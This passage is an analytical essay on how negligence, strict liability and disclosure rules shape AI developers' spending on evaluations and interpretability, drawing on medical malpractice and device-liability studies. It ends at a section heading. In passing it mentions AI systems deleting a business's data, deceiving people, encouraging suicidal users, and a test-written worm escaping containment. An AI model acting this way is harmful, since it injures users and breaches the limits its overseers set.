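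The second measure uses the text of about 114,000 medical patents. Galasso and Luo counted a patent as safety-related if its title or abstract contained a word such as "safe" or "reliable," or a word for a problem, such as "error" or "failure." They reasoned that inventors rarely mention failure so prominently unless they have a way to prevent it. About 6.6% of the patents qualified. During litigation, the safety-related share of a company's patents in the affected fields rose by 1.7 percentage points, then returned to its earlier level afterward.

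This shift is modest, though not trivial given how few patents qualified to begin with. The measure is also fairly crude. Calling a battery "reliable" may just mean that it lasts longer, and a company being sued has reasons to choose its words carefully. Still, the two measures have different flaws and point the same way, so I think it is more likely than not that lawsuits moved some research toward safety.

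*Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2023) uses the term "risk-mitigating technologies" for inventions that make accidents less likely or less severe. It sorts these technologies by whether customers will pay more for them and whether they help the company with lawsuits.

| Kind | Customers pay more | Helps with lawsuits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Yes | Yes | Syringes with retractable needles |
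| Differentiating | Yes | Little | Surgical robots |
| Defensive | Little | Yes | Childproof medicine containers |
| Ineffective | No | No | None given |

The labels describe a technology's value to the company rather than to patients. Childproof containers are "defensive" because many adults find them annoying to open, but they protect children. An "ineffective" technology could also prevent injuries, such as ones that victims would never have traced to the product. Galasso and Luo advise companies not to develop most technologies of this kind, which is sensible business advice but also shows that liability gives companies little reason to develop them.

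Bad publicity, like lawsuits, can move research toward safety. After *The New York Times* reported that patients had received too much radiation from medical scans and treatment, manufacturers introduced CT scanners that could cut the dose by up to 80–90%. Hospitals had caused most of the accidents by setting up the machines wrongly, but the publicity made buyers want safer scanners. Big lawsuits usually bring publicity too, so even a good study of litigation partly measures the effect of publicity.

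### What carries over to AI

The implant episode is relevant to AI because a few large developers sell models to many small companies, some of which couldn't pay for a serious accident. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw. A developer that earns $20,000 a year from a small therapy app might well cut the app off rather than risk a $10 million lawsuit. The developer would then have less reason to study how its model treats distressed users, and the app's makers would no longer have a model whose safety they could improve.

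It made sense for Congress to protect DuPont because the company sold a general-purpose material and had no special knowledge of jaw joints. But an AI developer trains the model that gives the harmful answer and can often change how it behaves. A law that copied the 1998 act and protected AI developers from claims over their customers' apps could give the companies best placed to do safety research less reason to do it.

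The lawsuit study is more encouraging because, while patients were suing them, device companies kept inventing and did somewhat more work on safety. But it suggests that the extra work may stop when the lawsuits end. That would matter more for interpretability research, which may take many years to produce useful results, than for evaluations, which a developer can run in weeks.

It is hard to say how far these findings apply to evaluations and interpretability, because the studies mostly count patents and new products. Developers have little reason to patent an evaluation, and interpretability researchers generally publish their methods or keep them inside the company, so a developer could double its spending on both without filing more patents.

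Product launches are also a poor measure of safety research. A device company that tests a new implant for an extra two years and then abandons it has done a lot of safety research, but in the FDA's records it looks the same as a company that did none. AI developers can also change a model that is already in use, so a safer version may never appear as a new product. Counting safety papers would measure the research more directly, but it has the same weakness as counting words in patents, since a developer facing a lawsuit can easily put "safety" in more titles. Better evidence would come from records of how much staff time and computing power developers give to each kind of research before and after their legal risk changes.

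## Negligence and the research a court can see

Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if a court finds that it failed to take reasonable care. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, safety work can therefore save the company money both by making accidents less likely and by making a court less likely to blame the company if one happens anyway. Some projects would prevent many accidents but do little to convince a jury that the company was careful, so the research that saves a company the most money may not prevent the most harm.

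### The fault test

The best-known version of the test comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away, and Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand compared the burden of that precaution with the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. Economists have since refined the comparison. If an accident would do H dollars of harm, and a company could lower its chance from p₀ to p₁ by spending B dollars, the company is at fault for not doing so when

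B < (p₀ − p₁)H

A careful company takes any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it removes. This formula is an economist's idea of how jurors should decide negligence cases, and jurors rarely do the arithmetic.

The illustrative developer, which risks a $400 million accident, can spend $5 million on evaluations that remove $8 million of expected harm a year or on interpretability research that removes $16 million. Its records package removes none. A court that knew all this would expect the developer to choose interpretability. If the developer did so, it would owe nothing for the accidents that still happened, and its total cost would be $5 million. If it chose the evaluations, it would be at fault and could have to pay for every accident, for an expected total cost of $37 million.

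Liability therefore drops sharply once a company meets the standard. Under strict liability the developer saves $8 million a year by choosing interpretability over evaluations, but under negligence it saves $32 million. The drop is smaller if the court can tell which accidents interpretability would have prevented, because a careless company owes nothing for harm that care wouldn't have avoided. The developer with the evaluation suite would then pay victims $8 million a year, for a total cost of $13 million, and interpretability would still be the better choice.

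So the fault test itself isn't biased against interpretability, but real courts know much less than this one. A plaintiff usually has to name a specific precaution that the company failed to take. An expert witness can say with some confidence what a standard test would have caught, but nobody can say what two years of interpretability research would have discovered. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore have little reason to accuse a company of neglecting such research, so the company has little to gain in court from doing it.

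The same problem affects research that goes beyond what courts expect. Suppose the developer has met the standard and could fund a $2 million project that would lower the chance of an accident from 6% to 5%. This would prevent $4 million of expected harm, so a strictly liable developer would fund it. Under negligence, the project saves the developer nothing unless a court would have known to require it.

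### The developer's choice when courts see only some precautions

Now suppose the court can judge some precautions better than others. If the developer does nothing, the chance that the court finds it at fault after an accident is 80%. Evaluations lower that chance to 40% and the records package to 50%, but interpretability leaves it at 80%. These figures, like the others in the example, are illustrative.

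| Project | Cost | Expected harm | Chance of being found at fault | Expected payment to victims | Total private cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $40m | 80% | $32m | $32m |
| Evaluation suite | $5m | $32m | 40% | $12.8m | $17.8m |
| Interpretability | $5m | $24m | 80% | $19.2m | $24.2m |
| Records package | $1m | $40m | 50% | $20m | $21m |

The developer buys the evaluation suite, even though interpretability would have prevented twice as much harm. Even the records package, which prevents no harm, is a better buy for the developer than interpretability.

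Most of the evaluation suite's value to the developer comes from its effect on the jury. If the suite prevented accidents but left the chance of a fault finding at 80%, it would save the developer $6.4 million a year, barely more than it costs. Making a fault finding less likely saves another $12.8 million.

The result depends on the assumption that interpretability does nothing to persuade a court. If interpretability lowered the chance of a finding of fault below about 67%, it would beat the records package, and below about 53% it would beat the evaluation suite too. It could therefore rank first even if juries still found evaluations more impressive. But the records package would beat everything else in the table if it lowered that chance below 42%.

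Records look wasteful here partly because the developer can fund only one project. Suppose it could also spend $1 million documenting its interpretability work, and this lowered the chance that a court would find it at fault to 50%. The total cost would be $18 million, almost as low as with the evaluation suite. So good records can be useful when they let a court see a precaution that works.

### What mock jurors do with fault

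Nobody has measured how much each kind of safety research changes a developer's chance of being found at fault. In a related study, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where a generative AI system was involved in an accidental harm. In one case, the system deleted a business's data. Each participant read two cases and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI system itself.

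About 36% of participants put some fault on the AI in at least one case. Since nobody can sue an AI system, the researchers then told participants to leave it out and divide the fault again. One participant first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, that participant gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company would have had 55% if it had absorbed the AI's share.

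Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage. It happened in 73% of the responses that had put fault on the AI. Much of it may reflect people scaling up the other three shares to total 100%. When the researchers allowed for that, 27% of the responses still moved extra fault to the victim or the user.

Blame leakage would make every kind of safety work less valuable to a developer that deploys its own system. If each party paid only its own share of a $400 million loss, a company would pay $120 million if it were 30% at fault and $220 million if it were 55% at fault. A company that expects juries to blame its users therefore has less reason to spend money preventing the accident.

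Participants also tended to assign more fault to whoever they thought had a duty to prevent the harm and the ability to do so. When they judged that one party had more of this duty and ability than another, they gave it at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with about 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. This could be a problem for safety research, because research often gives a company the ability to prevent a harm. A developer that learned how to stop its system from deleting files but didn't use the method would probably look worse than one that never learned how.

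The experiment didn't vary the company's safety measures, so it can't show whether jurors find evaluations more persuasive than interpretability or paperwork. Researchers could easily test this by describing the same accident to every participant and changing only what the company had done beforehand. The answers might still differ from real verdicts, because jurors hear days of testimony and argue with each other before they decide.

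### Doing what the rest of the industry does

Jurors who can't judge a precaution on its merits can still ask whether other companies take it. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that this helps safety practices spread, because a company that skips a practice most developers have adopted risks being found negligent, even if no regulation requires it. Practices could spread quickly among frontier AI developers, since there are only a handful of them.

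But courts' reliance on custom can also discourage unusual research. The law professors Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argued in "Torts and Innovation" (2008) that using custom as the benchmark in effect taxes innovators and subsidizes companies that copy conventional technology. A company that matches its rivals is fairly safe in court even if a better precaution exists, but one that replaces the usual precaution with a new one has to persuade a jury that the new one is at least as good.

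The illustrative developer shows how an industry can get stuck this way. If its rivals all run evaluations, the costs in the table apply, and interpretability costs $6.4 million a year more than evaluations. Suppose instead that its rivals all do interpretability research, so juries expect it. The chance of a fault finding might then be 40% after interpretability and 80% after evaluations. Interpretability would cost the developer $14.6 million in total, compared with $30.6 million for evaluations. Every developer would be better off if they all chose interpretability, but the first to switch would lose money until the others followed. A shared industry standard could solve this problem if the companies agreed on what good interpretability work looks like.

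Matching the rest of the industry isn't a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off the New Jersey coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather warnings that would have sent them into port. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand, who also decided this case, held the owners liable. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt "new and available devices."

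A plaintiff could use *The T.J. Hooper* against an AI industry that neglected a cheap, effective evaluation, but it would be much less useful against one that neglected interpretability. Radios were already on sale, and a storm warning would clearly have helped the tugs. Faulting developers for not having worked out how their models think is more like faulting the tug owners for not having invented the radio. The case therefore gives companies a reason to use finished research, but much less reason to start their own.

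### Whether a court can condemn a release

Suppose a developer knows that its model sometimes deceives people, but nobody knows how to stop it. The company takes every available precaution and releases the model. A plaintiff who can't name a missing precaution might still argue that the company shouldn't have released the model at all. Economists distinguish between the care level, which is how carefully someone does something, and the activity level, which is how much they do it, if at all. Whether negligence law covers the activity level matters a great deal for foundational research, because it deals mostly with failures that no existing precaution can prevent.

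Weil expects courts in negligence cases to consider only how much care a developer took. When the driver of an SUV runs over a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil thinks courts will likewise not ask whether it was reasonable to build an AI system when so little is known about making one safe. If so, a developer can ignore any danger that nobody can yet prevent, and it has no legal reason to learn how to prevent it.

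Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with some changes, as the main rule for both developing and releasing AI models. Ramakrishnan's article with van der Merwe and Anderljung gives examples of how a court might apply it. In one, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm to see whether it can, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment. In another, a company releases a model without checking carefully how criminals could misuse it or adding effective safeguards, and someone uses it to cause millions of dollars of damage. Both companies may well be liable. But each failed to take an available precaution, so the examples don't fully answer Weil.

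In ordinary negligence law, courts sometimes decide that a reasonable person would have avoided an activity altogether. A woman who lends her car to a visibly drunk friend is careless for lending it, however well she maintained the brakes. A man who knows he has uncontrolled seizures is careless for driving at all.

Weil is therefore probably too pessimistic about particular releases. Courts can rarely tell whether an ordinary car trip was worthwhile, since people make millions of them and seldom record why. But launching a major AI model is a single decision, and a plaintiff can demand executives' emails and meeting records about it in discovery. If the company's own tests showed that the model was dangerous, a jury can ask why the company released it.

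Weil's view is more convincing when the whole industry accepts the same risk. Every leading developer releases models whose failures it can't fully explain. A jury deciding what a reasonable developer would have done is unlikely to conclude that they all should have stopped releasing models.

When a court does consider whether the release itself was reasonable, interpretability can become the best investment under negligence too. Suppose the illustrative system produces $30 million a year in total benefits. With no safety work it causes $40 million of expected harm, so releasing it is unreasonable. Evaluations lower the harm to $32 million, which still exceeds the benefits. Interpretability research lowers it to $24 million, and adding the $5 million cost of the research brings the total to $29 million, so the release is worthwhile. The developer would have to do the interpretability research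 or keep the system off the market.

This works only when the risks and benefits are fairly close. If the system were worth $100 million a year, releasing it would be reasonable even without research, and the developer would go back to choosing whatever research impressed a jury. The jury would also have to estimate both figures for a technology whose dangers experts disagree about. Negligence therefore seems likely to deter some reckless launches but, on average, do little to pay for foundational research.

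Ramakrishnan proposes adding to negligence law a version of product liability's malfunction doctrine, which lets a plaintiff ask a jury to infer a defect from the way a product failed. If a model did something that closely resembled a crime, or clearly fell short of what people could legitimately expect, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the company had been careless. This might give companies more reason to prevent bizarre behavior by whatever method worked, because victims would no longer have to name the missing precaution. The company could still present its own evidence of care, and evaluations would probably remain easier to present than interpretability.

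### Federal proposals for a duty of care

Congress has been considering a federal duty of care for AI companies. One early version was the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

A separate group of senators began negotiating a narrower duty later in the year. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on September 11 that the duty would cover only the most advanced models, which companies would have to design with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks." The government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on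 certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons.

*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. Rozen couldn't immediately determine what would count as reasonable. The senators had published no text and disagreed mainly over who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by the end of the month. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

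Having to prove its care to an official gives a company much the same incentives as having to prove it to a jury. The company would spend more on evaluations with clear results, and probably more on paperwork. Government auditors would make paperwork less useful because they could test the model themselves. They might also be better than a jury at recognizing good interpretability research, depending on whom the government hires. It is unclear whether the limit on state laws would also block negligence lawsuits over the same catastrophic risks. If it did, officials would have to replace whatever pressure those lawsuits now put on companies.

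By early December, three other bills had drawn more attention. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes them as similar in structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Under any of these bills, developers would have a reason to fund evaluations even if no one sued them.

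The bipartisan draft SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has separately drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The effect on research would depend on whether developers could escape liability by showing they had been careful. If they could, the illustrative developer would still do best to fund precautions that a court can easily check; otherwise, it would go back to funding interpretability.

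## Uncertain standards and the evidence from defensive medicine

In the last section's example, the developer knew how likely a court was to find it at fault. A real developer has only a rough idea, because a jury may judge its 2026 safety budget in 2030 by standards that nobody has settled yet. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) showed that this uncertainty can make a company take too much care or too little. Most of the evidence on how people respond to it comes from medicine, because doctors have long worked under a vague duty of reasonable care.

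### Why uncertainty can push care either way

Uncertainty weakens the reason to take care because a careless company may escape liability. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, gives the example of a driver who could slow down at a cost of $4 and prevent $6 of expected harm. Slowing down is worthwhile for society. But if there is only a 50% chance that a court would hold the driver liable, slowing down saves the driver just $3 in expected damages, which is less than the $4 cost, so the driver keeps speeding.

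Uncertainty also gives a company a new reason to take extra care. A court may find even a careful company at fault, and extra care makes that less likely. This can be worth a lot, since a company found at fault often has to pay for the whole accident.

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out which effect is larger. As before, a company spends x dollars on care, and the expected harm is p(x)H. Let q(x) be the chance that a court finds the company at fault after an accident. The company's average cost is

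x + q(x)p(x)H

At the ideal amount of care, one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. The company would have paid only a fraction q(x) of that harm, so it saves q(x) dollars from having fewer accidents. It also saves −q′(x)p(x)H dollars because the court is less likely to blame it for the accidents that remain. The company will spend more than the ideal amount when these savings add up to more than a dollar, or

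−q′(x)p(x)H > 1 − q(x)

The company will spend too little when the left side is smaller. Under strict liability it always pays, so both sides are zero and it spends the right amount.

Suppose the illustrative developer has reached the ideal amount of care, with $24 million a year of expected harm remaining. Another $1 million of safety work would prevent $1 million of harm. A court would have a 50% chance of finding the developer at fault, so the developer expects to pay victims $12 million a year. If the extra work lowers that chance by 1 percentage point, the expected payment falls to $11.27 million. The developer would save only $730,000 by spending $1 million, so it stops short of the ideal amount. If the work lowers the chance by 3 points, the developer saves $1.19 million and goes past the ideal amount.

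The developer's incentive also depends on how much expected harm remains. If only $4 million were left, the same 3-point drop would save the developer $590,000, so it would spend too little. Calfee and Craswell therefore expect too little care mainly where ideal care would remove nearly all the risk. They also show that a company may take too much care even if courts are right on average and equally likely to require too much or too little.

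Schwartz concludes that too much care is the more likely result unless juries differ greatly about what is reasonable. The closer together their views are, the more juries a little extra care can satisfy. AI developers probably face widely scattered views for now, because courts have decided so few cases about their safety work. But this may vary by type of research. Courts can judge evaluations more easily than interpretability research, so a single company could well spend too much on evaluations and too little on interpretability.

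### When a company pays only for the harm it could have prevented

The argument that uncertain standards lead to too much care assumes that the company pays for all the harm from an accident. Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady argued that a careless person should pay only for harm that proper care would have prevented. In Kahan's example, which Schwartz retells, a cricket ground needs a fence to protect passersby. The ideal height is 10 feet, but courts mistakenly demand 11. If the owner pays only for harm that an 11-foot fence would have prevented, building the extra foot saves him only the harm from balls that fly between 10 and 11 feet high. That harm is smaller than the cost of the extra foot, since 10 feet is ideal, so the owner has no reason to build higher than 10 feet. On this view, uncertainty can only reduce care.

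It is much harder to tell whether another month of testing would have stopped a chatbot from giving one user dangerous advice than whether a ball would have cleared a fence. Schwartz suspects that when causation is this hard to determine, courts often ignore it and make the careless party pay for all the harm. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be lenient about causation in AI cases, which could lead developers to take too much care. If Weil is right that many claims will fail for lack of proof of causation, developers are more likely to take too little.

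This also affects how large damages should be. The traditional advice is to multiply damages to make up for the wrongdoers who escape liability, so a 50% chance of liability would call for double damages. Calfee and Craswell show that this is too much when a company already pays for whole accidents. In the $24 million example, the right multiplier is about 1.4 if the extra work lowers the chance of a finding of fault by 1 percentage point. If the work lowers it by 3 points, the right multiplier is about 0.84, so courts should award less than the full loss.

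When a safety decision is closer to a yes or no than to a choice of how much to spend, court errors in either direction reduce the reason to comply. A perfect court would always blame the illustrative developer for skipping the interpretability project and never blame it for accidents after doing the project, so the project would save the developer $40 million a year in payments. If the court is wrong 30% of the time in each direction, the developer expects to pay $28 million without the project and $7.2 million with it, so the project saves only $20.8 million.

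### What doctors do when patients can sue

Schwartz complained that nobody knew how often courts make these mistakes or how people respond. The second question is partly answered by research on defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests or avoid risky procedures and patients, mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that 31% of American doctors have been sued at some point, and that more than 70% of the claims led to no payment.

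Economists usually study defensive medicine by looking at what happens when a state makes malpractice suits less rewarding. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) examined all elderly Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Reforms that directly reduced the legal pressure on doctors and hospitals, such as limits on damages, lowered medical spending by 5–9%. The reforms had no substantial effect on deaths or complications, which suggests that much of the care they eliminated had done patients little good.

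States that reform their laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect medical spending. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found a better comparison in the American military's health system. Active-duty patients treated by military doctors on a base can't sue for malpractice. They can sue if they go to a civilian hospital, and their family members can sue wherever they are treated. Frakes and Gruber compared the care active-duty patients received on and off base, and used the care their family members received to account for other differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients moved to hospitals they could sue.

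NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that the records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. By both methods, hospital spending was about 5% lower when patients couldn't sue. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower. Patients did no worse on the available measures, such as deaths and readmissions, though the researchers didn't regard this as conclusive. The published paper calls its evidence for the 5% figure "suggestive."

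The large effect on testing is what one would expect if doctors favor precautions they can prove in court. A scan leaves a dated record that a doctor can show a jury, but thinking carefully about a case leaves almost no evidence.

But the wider evidence on testing is mixed. Among the stronger studies Courtemanche and Garuccio review, one found that damage caps reduced orders for X-rays and similar scans, while another found that caps increased spending on imaging. One possible reason is that a cap lowers the payout but still leaves the doctor exposed to a lawsuit. If doctors order tests mainly to avoid blame, as seems likely, complete immunity should change their behavior much more than a cap does.

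### When less liability leads to more surgery

Fear of lawsuits doesn't always lead to more treatment. In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2006) studied a 10% sample of American birth records from 1989 to 2001, from states that had changed their malpractice laws. They found that caps on damages for pain and suffering raised the rate of cesarean sections by about 5%, the opposite of what one might expect if lawsuits caused the country's high rate, as many people believe.

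A different reform, which tied each party's payments more closely to its own share of the fault, lowered it by about 7%. Under the traditional "deep pockets" rule that the reform changed, a patient hurt by several people's mistakes can collect the full amount from any one of them, so a hospital may have to pay for a doctor's error.

Currie and MacLeod's explanation is that doctors were already performing too many cesareans, partly because fees were roughly double those for ordinary births. The surgery carries risks for the mother and child, so the more liability doctors face for mistakes, the more reason they have to avoid unnecessary cesareans despite the higher fee.

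Complications followed the same pattern. Caps raised the rate of preventable complications by 6%, and reform of the deep pockets rule lowered it by 13%. Neither reform affected complications that a doctor can't prevent, such as a baby being in the wrong position. This is good evidence that doctors' effort changed, because a general change in mothers' health would probably have affected both kinds of complication. Neither reform had a measurable effect on the babies' condition at birth.

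Most of these laws covered all kinds of injury, so states probably didn't pass them in response to problems in maternity wards. Courts also struck some of them down, which let the researchers see what happened after a reform ended.

Later studies also cast doubt on the idea that lawsuits are the main cause of unnecessary surgery. Safrin (2018), in *The C-Section Epidemic*, found that women in states with damage caps were no less likely to have a cesarean than women in other states. This is a weaker test than Currie and MacLeod's because it compares different states without a change in the law. *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability* (2022) reports more surgery for shoulder conditions in states where doctors faced less legal risk.

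When applied to AI, a cesarean is more like a profitable release than a safety test. A doctor earns a higher fee by operating, just as a developer earns money by launching a feature, and fear of liability can discourage both. Reducing a developer's liability might therefore lead to less defensive testing and more risky releases.

### How doctors respond to the standard itself

*The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes 2013) examines the standard courts use to judge doctors, whereas the studies above examine how much doctors or hospitals might have to pay. American courts traditionally judged a doctor against other doctors in the same area, but many states switched to a national standard. After a state switched, its use of various treatments and tests moved 30–50% closer to the national average.

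If doctors in one state perform an operation on 30 of every 1,000 patients and the national figure is 20, Frakes's estimate implies that a national standard would bring the state's figure down to between 25 and 27. In a state that started at 10, the figure would rise to between 13 and 15. The law moved doctors toward the national norm, whether that meant more treatment or less.

This is probably the most relevant of the medical studies for research budgets, because it shows doctors changing their practice when the legal benchmark changes, even if the size of damages doesn't. If courts start comparing AI developers with whichever company runs the most thorough evaluations, the others will probably run more of them. But the study also shows the limits of such a standard, because doctors became more alike, which makes patients safer only if the national practice is better than the local one.

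*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* used hospital records and found signs that treatment quality improved when states began to expect more of their doctors, but no sign that it fell when states began to expect less. Perhaps doctors who have learned a better method keep using it after the legal pressure eases. If AI developers behave the same way, a demanding standard could do lasting good even if courts later relax it.

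### Whether patients end up safer

Across the literature, liability seems to affect what doctors do more than how well patients fare. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed the available studies and found that most showed no link between doctors' legal risk and the quality or results of care. Of the twelve studies that used measures such as patient satisfaction and standard safety indicators, seven found no link and five found one in at least some analyses.

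A study that finds no link may have been unable to detect one. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published alongside the review, points out that doctors often misunderstand the law and don't respond to real differences in their legal risk. It also warns that combining studies of minor legal changes with studies of claims and insurance premiums may have biased the review toward finding no link.

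The strongest evidence that liability protects patients comes from *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022). Zabinski and Black studied Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Hospitals in those states went on to have higher rates of certain preventable, nonfatal injuries than hospitals in other states.

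Courtemanche and Garuccio are more favorable to caps. In a review funded by a hospital association, they conclude that caps usually reduce spending and the amount of care without making patients worse off, though tests and obstetrics are exceptions. They give more weight to studies that follow states as their laws change, but counting how many studies reach each conclusion can't show the size of an effect. Counting could also miss a real increase in rare injuries if most of the studies looked at deaths.

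I think malpractice liability prevents some injuries but also leads to a modest amount of wasted care. The waste seems smaller than doctors' complaints suggest. Even complete immunity lowered hospital spending by only about 5%, and some of the spending it eliminated may have helped patients in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

### How anesthesia became safer

None of these studies shows liability producing new knowledge, because doctors mostly choose among existing treatments. The best-known exception is anesthesia. *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.* (Hyman and Silver 2005) asks whether malpractice liability contributes to poor care or helps improve it, and anesthesia is the usual example of liability helping.

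In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists were about 3% of insured American doctors but accounted for about 11% of malpractice payouts, and their insurance premiums were among the highest in medicine. In 1982 the ABC program *20/20* told viewers that anesthesia accidents would kill or brain-damage 6,000 people that year. Often the patient had stopped getting oxygen and nobody had noticed in time. For example, a doctor might put the breathing tube into the esophagus instead of the windpipe.

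Ellison Pierce, who soon became president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, made patient safety a priority. In 1985 he helped found the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, with money from the society, equipment makers and insurers. The foundation paid for research that no individual doctor would have funded, including early work on a realistic simulator in which anesthesiologists could practice handling emergencies.

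At about the same time, the society began the Closed Claims Project. Insurers let anesthesiologists read the files of closed malpractice claims, and the reviewers recorded what had gone wrong and whether anyone could have prevented it. Serious accidents were too rare for any one doctor or hospital to see a pattern, but the insurers had files from across the country. Breathing problems were the largest cause of serious injury. In one analysis of more than 1,000 claims, the reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries.

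Two devices looked especially useful. A pulse oximeter measures blood oxygen through a clip on the patient's finger, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, which quickly reveals a misplaced breathing tube. Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted minimum monitoring standards in 1985, after studying the claims against their own anesthesiologists. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards in 1986 and later strengthened them to require pulse oximetry. Some insurers charged lower premiums to doctors who followed the standards.

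Claims for death or permanent brain damage fell from more than half of anesthesia claims in the mid-1970s to about a quarter by 2000. Adjusted for inflation, anesthesiologists paid less for malpractice insurance in the mid-2000s than they had twenty years earlier.

### How much of the improvement liability explains

Liability almost certainly helped start this work. High premiums gave the whole profession a financial reason to act, and the lawsuits produced the data the researchers used. It is much harder to say how many injuries liability prevented, because several other things were changing at once. Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer in Boston, had been studying anesthesia errors since the 1970s. The television program embarrassed the profession. Pulse oximeters became practical in the early 1980s because the technology had improved, and countries with far less malpractice litigation adopted them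 too.

The role of the monitors is also uncertain. Researchers from the Closed Claims Project found that, among claims from 1975 to 2000, the share involving death or brain damage had been falling since before the new monitors were common, and the decline didn't seem to be related to their spread. In a separate trial, researchers randomly assigned about 20,000 surgical patients in Denmark to have pulse oximetry or not. Doctors with the device noticed many more episodes of low oxygen, but their patients had about as many complications overall as the other patients. The trial was too small to rule out an effect on deaths, because so few patients die from anesthesia.

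Obstetricians and neurosurgeons also paid very high malpractice premiums, but neither group achieved as famous a safety improvement as anesthesiologists did. High legal costs probably weren't enough by themselves. Anesthesiologists also faced a few well-defined causes of patient injury and could buy devices that detected them.

The closest equivalent in AI would be a shared study of incidents, such as conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal users. Developers could look for common patterns and agree on safeguards. Anesthesia is a less encouraging example for interpretability, because the profession became safer even though scientists still don't fully understand how anesthetics affect the brain. Anesthesiologists didn't need that understanding to notice that a patient had stopped breathing.

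### Why AI developers may respond differently

Doctors rarely pay malpractice claims themselves because claims seldom exceed their insurance coverage. Currie and MacLeod explain that insurers set premiums by specialty and area rather than by each doctor's record. A careful obstetrician therefore pays about as much for insurance as a careless one nearby. Doctors mostly fear the lost time, stress and damage to their reputation that a claim can bring, especially since any payment on their behalf goes into a federal database that hospitals can search. A large AI developer that pays its own claims has a more direct financial reason to prevent harm, so it might respond more strongly to liability than doctors do.

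Defensive medicine also costs doctors very little. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may get paid for it, and the patient's health insurer usually covers the bill. A developer pays for its own evaluations, so it has more reason to avoid useless ones. But payment can't fully explain defensive testing, because military doctors, who are more likely to be on salary, still ordered more tests for patients who could sue.

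The most important difference between AI developers and doctors is that developers decide what research to do. They also have much more to gain from it, because a developer that finds a way to make its model safer can protect millions of users at once and avoid the claims they would have brought. A doctor who learns to prevent a mistake can protect only their own patients, which is why anesthesiologists had to pay for research together.

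This freedom also gives developers more room to be defensive, because they can design evaluations that they already expect their models to pass. A doctor who orders an unnecessary scan, by contrast, can't choose what it will show, and it occasionally reveals a tumor.

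## Shifting the burden of proof and forcing disclosure

A developer decides which tests to run on its models and holds most of the evidence about how they behave. Someone harmed by a model may have only a copy of a conversation. Lawmakers can narrow this gap by requiring the developer to disclose its evidence. They can also create a presumption, which makes the developer disprove a point the plaintiff would normally have to prove. Both changes affect how much a developer gains from understanding its own systems.

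### What the company has to disprove

A court can presume defect, fault or causation, and a company needs different evidence to rebut each. Suppose a man followed a chatbot's advice about a blocked drain and breathed toxic gas. If the court presumes the chatbot was defective, the company has to show that it was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Proof that the staff worked hard on safety doesn't help much, because a careful company can still sell a defective product. Test results for the version he used are more useful.

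If the court presumes fault, the company has to show that it took reasonable care. Records of its safety process then matter a great deal, including records of who read the test results and why they approved the release.

If the court presumes causation, the company has to show that the injury had another cause or would have happened anyway. For example, the man may have already mixed the chemicals when he asked his question. A log of the conversation might settle that.

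### The illustrative developer with the burden reversed

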